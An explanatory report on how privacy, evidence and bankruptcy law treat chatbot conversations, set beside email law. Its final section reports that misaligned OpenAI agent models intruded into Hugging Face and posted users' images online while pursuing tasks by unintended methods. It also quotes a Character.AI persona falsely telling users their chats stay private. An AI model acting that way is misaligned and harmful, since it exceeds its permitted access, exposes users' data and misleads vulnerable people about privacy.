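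The point isn't certain, because the same law can also cover an exchange between a person and a company. A lawyer could argue that a user is corresponding with Anthropic, although nobody there writes the replies. ChatGPT's group chats look much more like a messaging service, because several people write to each other as well as to the model.

If ordinary chats do fall outside the law that protects email, OpenAI can scan a European's chat for abuse images without the special exception Google needs to scan an email for the same pictures. That difference is odd, because people often tell a chatbot more than they would put in an email. Europe's law on personal data still protects the chat, as it does email.

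### Legitimate interest or consent

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. For training, companies mostly choose between consent, which requires a clear action by the user, and legitimate interest. OpenAI has relied on legitimate interest in its European privacy policy, which lets it leave training turned on by default. Users can object, but only if they know about the training.

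In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published an opinion accepting that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model if the company passes three tests. First, the company must have a lawful and clearly defined purpose. Second, training on the data must be necessary for that purpose, so the company fails if less intrusive data would do. Third, the company must weigh its interest against the rights of the people whose data it uses, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. It improves its case if it removes identifying details, lets people object without giving reasons, and gives them time to do so before training begins.

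A chatbot company can't easily claim that people expected a use of their data that they had never heard of, and in the 2024 survey of British adults, fewer than half of regular users knew that they could opt out. A prominent notice such as Anthropic's makes the claim more convincing than a switch in a submenu does.

Health data is a bigger difficulty, because the GDPR forbids companies to use it unless a special exception applies. The same ban covers data about religion, sex life and some other subjects. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but legitimate interest isn't. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court ruled that the ban applies to a whole set of data if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without being able to separate them. The man's chat about his headaches is about health, and OpenAI can't know that before he types it. The board left this problem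 out of its opinion.

The board also decided that whether a language model stores personal data depends on the model. Hamburg's data-protection authority had argued in July 2024 that language models never do, a view that would have suited the companies. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could get a person's data out of it, on purpose or by accident. If a company trained on data unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase the data or, in some cases, the model.

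### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, is the only EU regulator to have fined OpenAI over training. In December 2024 it announced a fine of 15 million euros. It said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate.

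The charge was narrower than that quotation suggests. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante held that OpenAI hadn't proved it had identified a legal basis before it began. A company could break that rule even if it had a good basis available. The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to report a March 2023 data breach, explain its practices clearly, check users' ages and run an information campaign the regulator had ordered.

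After OpenAI challenged the fine, the court suspended it in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court considered only one of OpenAI's ten objections, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains. That objection concerned which country's regulator was in charge. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary before the Garante reached its decision, so the case belonged to Ireland's regulator, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

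The court therefore didn't rule on whether OpenAI may train on people's chats. The European rule behind its decision sensibly saves a company from facing a different regulator in every country. But the Garante had begun investigating in March 2023, and it is hard to see why a company's move into another regulator's territory should undo more than a year of work. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that the system gives companies a reason to establish themselves where they prefer the regulator.

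### When a chat stops being personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong interest in what counts as anonymous. The EU's highest court considered this on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people who lost money when a Spanish bank collapsed. The agency replaced their names with codes that only it could match to the names, and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte.

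The court held that a person's opinion is personal data about that person. But a coded comment is personal data for a recipient only if that recipient has reasonable means of identifying the writer. The agency still had to tell people, when it collected their comments, that Deloitte might receive them, because the agency knew who the writers were.

OpenAI's reviewers are in a position much like Deloitte's. A chat without a username may not be personal data for a contractor who can't work out who wrote it, but it remains personal data for OpenAI as long as OpenAI can link it to an account. Under the ruling, removing the username doesn't excuse OpenAI from telling European users that contractors may read their chats. Contractors also see memory summaries, which make it harder to argue that a chat is anonymous even to them.

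In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative definition of personal data into the GDPR. The proposal would also confirm that legitimate interest can cover AI development, give people an unconditional right to object to it, and add a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in training sets despite a company's efforts to remove it. In February 2026 the data-protection board and the EU's privacy supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, which they thought went further than the court had.

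The exception for sensitive data would matter most for chatbots. It makes sense for a stray diagnosis in a trillion words of web text, but is harder to defend for a service that invites people to describe their symptoms, because sensitive data is an expected part of what the company collects.

### Changing the terms for old data

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users' protection depends heavily on what companies have promised. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as such. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses. The company had promised not to share customers' details but rented them to marketers anyway. It then changed its policy and applied the new version to details it had already collected.

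In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms so they can train on data they already hold may be unfair or deceptive. The warning is non-binding guidance, and a later commission may be less interested in enforcing it. But it may help explain why Anthropic applied its 2025 terms change only to new and resumed chats and made existing users answer a pop-up.

The FTC's most severe remedy is to make a company delete the models or algorithms it built from users' data. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents'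 permission.

A 2023 case against Amazon is more relevant to chatbots. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default, and kept some transcripts even after parents had asked it to delete the recordings. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and not to improve its products with data that people had asked it to delete.

These orders came from settlements, so they don't show what a court would decide if a company resisted. Deleting a chatbot used by a billion people would also cost far more than deleting a face-recognition model, so a regulator would probably hesitate to demand it over a few unlawfully used chats. No law gives the regulator a precise way to remove only those chats from the model.

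### California's rights

Californians can ask a company to delete personal information it has collected from them, and the company normally has 45 days to respond. The right doesn't cover properly de-identified data, and it has exceptions, including for security, legal duties and some internal uses that customers would expect. Since January 2025, the state's privacy law has also specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. This strengthens a request to remove someone's address from a chatbot's answers, but it doesn't solve the technical problem of removing the address from the model itself.

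A separate right lets people limit a company's use of sensitive information to purposes such as providing the service they asked for. The law explicitly distinguishes carriers from recipients by treating the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages as sensitive unless the company is the intended recipient. An email in Gmail is therefore sensitive information when Google holds it, but a chat with Gemini isn't sensitive merely because it is private correspondence, since Google is the intended recipient.

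A chat can still qualify because of its subject, since health information is sensitive in its own right. But the right to limit applies only if the company is trying to infer characteristics about the person. The man could invoke it if OpenAI used his chat about headaches to work out which medicines he might buy. If OpenAI used the chat only to improve ChatGPT's answers to medical questions, it could argue that it wasn't trying to infer anything about him.

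### What the laws leave open

Several of these laws raise the same unanswered question of whether a company needs to train on people's chats to provide a chatbot. Koh's reading of the Wiretap Act depends on what a provider needs for its service, and under the GDPR, training on the data must be necessary. The companies' treatment of business customers suggests that they don't need to train on chats, just as Google's school accounts suggested to Koh that Google could run Gmail without scanning for ads. A company could reply that business customers benefit from a model that consumers' chats have improved. A court would need figures to decide between these arguments, and the companies haven't published any.

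The laws also do little in practice for people who appear in someone else's chat. Koh protected people who wrote to Gmail users because they had sent the messages, but the island teacher's mother-in-law sent none, so wiretap law gives her no claim. In Europe she has rights over data about her stroke, including the right to ask for its deletion, but she would first have to know that her son-in-law had described it to a chatbot. OpenAI would then have to find her in a conversation that is stored under his name and may refer to her only as "my wife's mother".

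## Court orders, company sales and leaks

OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days unless it is legally required to keep them. For more than four months in 2025, a court order required it to keep deleted chats from every consumer account.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on millions of its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's replies as evidence that it reproduces their work, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete those chats. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data".

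The table shows which accounts the order covered, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The detail about temporary chats comes from VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

| Account | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted chats? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | yes, and temporary chats too |
| ChatGPT Team, a business plan | yes |
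| API, for developers | yes, unless the customer had a zero-data-retention agreement |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | no |

OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order. Its lawyers objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that Wang had no evidence to justify such a broad order and had disregarded the choices of hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI also complained about the engineering work involved and said the order conflicted with European data-protection law. Dataconomy reports that Stein rejected these arguments and pointed out that OpenAI's own terms let it keep data for legal reasons. The terms do allow that, but someone who deletes a chat about a rash is unlikely to expect it to be kept because of a newspaper's copyright claim.

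OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. A month later it was still storing some data from April to September, in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The data probably goes back to April because OpenAI's servers still held chats that users had deleted in the 30 days before the order. OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

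Suppose the man with the headaches lives in the United States and deleted a chat on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have removed it by 1 July, but it could still have had a copy in October, and there was no published date for deleting it. A shorter retention period wouldn't have helped him, because the order suspended deletion. The order didn't affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their text.

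### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. These numbered tens of billions, according to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, and the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. The publishers asked the court for all 20 million the next day, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

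On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. She refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI hadn't shown how users' privacy was at risk once it had de-identified the chats and a protective order restricted their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He wrote that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the chats' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

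Wang thought that even chats that seemed irrelevant were necessary for a complete analysis. This makes sense if the question is how often ChatGPT copies articles, since calculating a rate also requires counting the chats without copies. OpenAI later used the whole sample itself, saying in a brief of 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. The count comes from one side's expert and may leave out close paraphrases. At the same rate, 20 billion chats would contain about 24,000 copies.

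A sample of this size reaches a lot of people. If OpenAI had 20 billion chats and drew the sample at random, each chat had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. For someone with 500 saved chats, the chance that at least one went to the publishers' side would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The lawyers and experts who received the chats had no reason to look for any particular person.

A shorter retention period would have protected some of these users. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024. If OpenAI had always deleted chats after three months, most of the first year's chats would have been gone when The New York Times sued. After that, OpenAI would have had a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and a court might have suspended automatic deletion.

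Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools that could search its training data and outputs for their articles. A company facing such a request has a reason to keep more of its users' chats, even if the users would prefer it to keep fewer. In early November the publishers, who claim rights to 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

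### How lawsuits and investigations reach email

People and companies also have to preserve relevant email once they expect a lawsuit in the United States. A company suspends automatic deletion for the employees involved, and its lawyers later review the messages and hand over the relevant ones. The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving the contents of an account, such as a Gmail account, to private litigants. The other side has to ask the account holder, who therefore knows about the demand and can object.

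ChatGPT's users weren't parties to the publishers' case, and Wang refused to let one user who objected to the preservation order join. OpenAI argued for users' privacy, but it also had an interest in giving the publishers less evidence. A similar order for email would have required Google to keep everyone's deleted messages in case some users had received pirated articles. The publishers had a better reason to ask for ChatGPT's replies, which are OpenAI's product and so are evidence of what OpenAI did, whereas email between users isn't evidence of Google's conduct.

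Police investigating a crime can require an email provider, without a judge's permission, to preserve an account's contents for 90 days while they seek a warrant. They can renew the request for another 90 days. If the owner then deletes a message, the provider keeps the preserved copy. Such a request can override a deletion promise as completely as Wang's order did, but it normally covers particular accounts instead of every user's.

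Investigations have exposed email on a large scale too. In 2003 an American energy regulator published hundreds of thousands of messages from employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, including some about their private lives. Researchers still use a collection of these messages. Routine deletion before the investigation would have spared many of the employees this exposure, but destroying relevant messages after it began could have been a crime.

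### Whether a chat can be privileged

Attorney–client privilege lets people keep confidential conversations with their lawyers out of court. In February 2026, a federal court in New York ruled that it didn't cover Bradley Heppner's chats with Claude. Heppner, a financier charged with fraud, had used Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers after receiving a grand jury subpoena. FBI agents found 31 documents recording the chats when they searched his home. Neither the judge nor the parties knew of an earlier ruling on the question, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026).

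Attorney-client privilege requires that a communication be between client and lawyer, be kept confidential, and be for the purpose of legal advice. Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI* explains that Heppner's chats with Claude failed at least two of these tests and probably all three. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. On confidentiality, Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, which let the company train on chats and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Rakoff also denied the chats *work-product* protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner had made them on his own initiative.

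A federal court in Michigan reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case in which one party had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare the case. The court treated the ChatGPT material as protected work product. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a person without a lawyer has to do the preparation a lawyer would do, while Heppner had lawyers who could have directed his preparation. The confidentiality rules also differ. Sharing information with an outsider usually ends attorney–client privilege, but it ends work-product protection only if it gives the opponent access or makes that likely.

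WLF (2026), a legal foundation in Washington, notes that Rakoff left open what would happen if a lawyer told a client to use AI, or if the chatbot wasn't open to the public. A business account could have a stronger claim to confidentiality, because its contract normally rules out training. But that may not be enough. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning extends to some business services that let non-lawyer employees ask legal questions.

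Attorney-client privilege is easier to keep in email than in chatbot conversations. A client who emails a lawyer through Gmail normally keeps the privilege, even though Google's software processes the message, because the lawyer is the recipient and Google only carries it. Notes in an unshared Google document are more like Heppner's chats, because no lawyer takes part in writing them.

OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting the preservation order, and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or doctor. A privilege would be valuable to people who ask about their health or legal trouble. But lawyers and doctors accept strict duties of confidentiality in return, and a chatbot company that trains on these conversations by default hasn't accepted comparable duties. A broad privilege could also help OpenAI withhold evidence of its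 mistakes, so lawmakers should let the user, not the company, decide whether to claim it.

A shorter retention period at Anthropic wouldn't have changed Heppner's case, because the FBI took the documents from his home.

### Selling Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, sometimes for weeks or months, and stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company behind it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell all or most of its assets. The user data include conversations, IP addresses, locations and risk scores, according to Dupré's *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (2026).

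Thirty-nine states, Washington, D.C., and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on whether and how a bankrupt company may sell personal data. American bankruptcy law requires an ombudsman only when a sale would break the company's privacy policy, and Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

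The states had also proposed nine conditions for handling the data, but Character.AI left all of them out of its 48-page draft contract for bidders (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). By late November the group had grown to 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and Washington, D.C. They said Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Both sides could be quoting the policy accurately, since companies often promise not to sell personal data but reserve the right to transfer it if the business changes hands, an exception most readers would miss.

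The chatbot itself had told some users that their conversations were private. In tests by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (quoted by Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The software could not guarantee this, but a lonely teenager might have believed it.

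The first bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI chose the bidder's $10 million offer to open the auction. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the backer be named. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

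Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI describes the division of its assets in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

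| Asset | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| App, website, brand and AI models | Smirks and Pangs |
| Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories | Smirks and Pangs |
| A non-exclusive licence to some intellectual property, and certain legal claims | Disney, for $20 million |
| Accounts and data of users under 18 | not to Smirks and Pangs |

The court still has to approve both sales, at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around 31 December.

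Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner, Octave Advisors, will run the service and users will keep access to their chats. That distinction is fair. AOL users' mailboxes also got a new owner when Bending Spoons bought the company, and most users would have been angrier to lose their mail. But a new owner can change the service's policies, and people who confided in Character.AI did not choose to share their chats with Octave Advisors.

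Excluding minors' accounts only partly answers the states' most serious objection. According to the states, minors hold 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts. Character.AI can exclude only the minors it has identified, so the chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may go to the buyer. In its announcement, the company also didn't explain what will happen to chats that adult users wrote as children, or whether it will delete the data it doesn't transfer. If it trained its models on children's chats, the buyer will also get what the models learned from them. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until the court knows how the company built its models.

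A shorter retention period would have prevented much of this harm, because a bankrupt company can't sell chats it has already deleted. Deleting everything after a month would have ruined a service built on long relationships, but Character.AI could have deleted abandoned accounts, as Google and Microsoft do. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations in 2025. After giving those users time to save what they wanted, it had little reason to keep their old chats, except as evidence in lawsuits.

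### Shared chats in search results

In July 2025 Fast Company reported that a Google search could find nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, some of them about mental health and relationships. Users had shared these conversations with ChatGPT's Share button, which creates a web page that anyone with the link can open. For a chat to appear in search results, the user also had to tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller, paler text below the box said that the chat could then appear in web searches.

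OpenAI had asked for consent, and the option was off by default. But someone sending a chat to a sister might have thought "discoverable" meant that she could find it. OpenAI removed the option within about a day of the report. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". OpenAI also worked to remove the pages from search results, but 404 Media soon reported that a researcher had already copied nearly 100,000 shared conversations.

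xAI had given its users less warning. In August 2025 Forbes found that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Pressing Grok's share button published the chat on a page that search engines could read, without a separate box to tick.

Google Docs had a similar problem in July 2018, when the Russian search engine Yandex showed people's documents in its results, including some containing passwords. The owners had made these documents available to anyone with the link, probably assuming nobody else would find it. Ordinary email doesn't carry this risk, because sending a message doesn't create a web page.

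A shorter retention period for chats would have done little here, because a search engine can index a page within days and other people can copy it. Shared links that expired after a week unless the user extended them would have helped more, because old pages would have been off the web before the researcher could copy them. Most people who send a chat to a friend don't need the link to work for years.

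### The images OpenAI's agents posted

The leak of ChatGPT users' images that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 was part of a wider problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes models solving hard tasks with methods their developers hadn't intended. The most serious case OpenAI has found was an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI found the image leak while reviewing its agents' past activity and says the leak happened before it added new safeguards, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

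News reports differ on two details of the leak. The Jerusalem Post reports 53 images, but OpenAI counted 53 instances. *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (The Brussels Times, 2026) notes that it isn't clear whether each instance involved one image or one user with several. The article also says the users had agreed to training. Mills reports only that they hadn't opted out, which is more accurate because OpenAI opts users in by default.

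OpenAI says a filter had removed the link between the images and their owners, but a face or an address on a letter could still identify someone. When OpenAI disclosed the leak, some images were still online, and it expected the full investigation to take months.

Email also leaks. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into the company's email service and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. They could copy only what was still in the mailboxes, so a shorter retention period or employees deleting old mail would have reduced the damage.

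ChatGPT users couldn't have protected their pictures in the same way. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how old the pictures were, so it's unclear whether deleting training copies sooner would have removed them in time. Deleting the chats sooner probably wouldn't have helped, because the agents had access to separate training copies. OpenAI could have prevented the leak by keeping users' pictures away from agents that could reach the internet.
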